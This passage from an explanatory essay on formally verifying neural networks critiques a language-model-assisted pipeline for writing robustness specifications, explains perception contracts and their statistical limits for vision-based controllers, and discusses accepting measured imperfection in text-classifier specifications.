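2. Grounding DINO, a vision model that finds objects from a description, draws a rectangle around the beak.
3. The user looks at the rectangle. If the user rejects it, the program answers "unknown".
4. Ordinary code writes a local robustness query in which only the pixels inside the rectangle can change.
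5. An existing solver answers the query.

Step 2 defines "beak" for the solver as whatever Grounding DINO encloses in the rectangle. For tabular data, such as credit applications, step 2 only looks up a column's number from its name.

Elboher and colleagues tried the program on a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and on records of 1,000 German credit applicants, and judged the translations by hand. The language models identified the right object in 85 to 98 per cent of cases and the right operation in 95 to 100 per cent. Grounding DINO did much worse, finding the right part of the photograph in 55 per cent of cases with its best single setting. At least one of the settings tried was right in 83 per cent of cases, but the program has no way to determine which. It could show all the rectangles and let the user choose.

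They print one counterexample but don't report how many properties the solver proved. They also describe a version for sound recordings, in which a user might require a network to detect a siren despite loud drilling. They did not implement the part that locates the drilling.

The paper claims that users can work this way without sacrificing soundness or completeness. That is true of the last step only. If the rectangle surrounds a leaf, the answer "safe" is a correct statement about the leaf. The approval step should catch this error, but in the published algorithm the user approves only the rectangle. Several other mistakes can still get through:

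- The instructions to the language model allow nine operations, including "remove", "add_noise" and "rotate". "Occlude" is not one of them, so the model has to replace the operation in the main example with a different one. A proof about adding noise doesn't cover a beak hidden behind a branch.
- Another example in the paper requires that a credit decision not change "for applicants younger than 50". The language model returns only an attribute and a direction of change, so the 50 is lost. The high scores on the credit data don't measure this, because they count only attributes and operations.
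- "Classified correctly" becomes "classified as before", although the bird classifier mislabels about a quarter of the photographs to begin with.

The size of the rectangle also matters. If every pixel in it can take any value, a proof still covers the beak when the rectangle is too large, but not when it is too small. In the looser of its two settings, the program discards any rectangle that contains another. This prevents it from choosing the whole bird, but can also leave part of the beak uncovered.

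Showing the user a few of the altered images that the query permits would expose many of these mistakes. Checking pictures instead of inequalities seems a fair substitute for reading a specification written in metres.

### Perception contracts

Suppose a camera and a vision network replace the car's position sensor. The proof about the car then requires the network to estimate the position to within 0.25 metres from any photograph the camera may take. This requirement is easy to state, but a solver can't check it without a formula for the image the camera produces at each position and in every kind of light.

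Perception contracts, which Astorga and colleagues developed in 2023, do not need such a formula. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a contract as a function that assigns a set of possible readings to each true state of the system. For the car at position p, the set would be all readings from p − 0.25 to p + 0.25. The set must include the vision network's actual readings, at least in a chosen range of environments, and be narrow enough for the safety proof to succeed.

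Loosening one requirement tightens the other. If the vision network needs an allowance of 0.5 metres instead of 0.25, the bound on the controller's forecast falls from 1.25 metres to 0.5.

The induction doesn't depend on how the readings are produced, so it works for a camera as well as a simple sensor. Researchers estimate the contract from data instead of proving it. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, earlier work built contracts for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove properties such as that a car does not leave its lane.

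Data can support a contract only statistically. If 1,000 independent test photographs all satisfy it, one can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3 per cent of photographs taken in the same conditions. At a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, a car that takes ten readings a second would get a bad one about every half minute on average. One bad reading does not necessarily make the car leave the road, but the proof no longer rules this out. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million requires about three million photographs without a single failure.

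The phrase "in the same conditions" matters as much as the number of photographs. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. Its algorithm uses data and the safety requirement to refine a contract, and determines in which positions and environments the system is safe. It can also find conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. An operator can avoid landing in those conditions, provided someone or something reliably recognises them. Conditions missing from the data, such as fresh snow on the runway, are harder to guard against.

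A running controller receives the reading but not the true position, so it needs a contract that works in the other direction, from the reading to the possible true positions. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) trains a model to estimate from the perceived value how large the error could be, so that the controller can allow for it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* starts from an ordinary contract and works out which states could have produced the reading. For the car, a reading of 2 metres could come from any position between 1.75 and 2.25 metres, and a cautious controller might act on the worst of these. Both methods are limited by the data they are based on.

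### The case for imperfect specifications

Casadio and colleagues, who include three of Vehicle's developers, give the best reply to the demand for a written specification. They argue that no program can decide in general whether two sentences mean the same thing, so a perfect embedding function will never exist. The same difficulty explains why machine learning succeeded with text where hand-written rules did not. In their view, people who verify text classifiers should accept the imperfection, measure it, and report the coverage and embedding error alongside the share of regions verified.

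This is a reasonable position for a task like disclosure. The law that requires a chatbot to identify itself doesn't give a formula either, and a filter with a known error rate is better than one with an unknown rate. Elboher and colleagues can also argue that better language and vision models will improve their translations without any change to the solver. But a better detector only makes wrong rectangles rarer, and the guarantee still depends on an unverified component.

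The reply also depends on good measurements, and current ones rely heavily on program-generated sentences. A stronger test would collect new questions from real users, have several people label them, and count how many fall inside verified regions of the right class and how many fall inside those of the wrong class.
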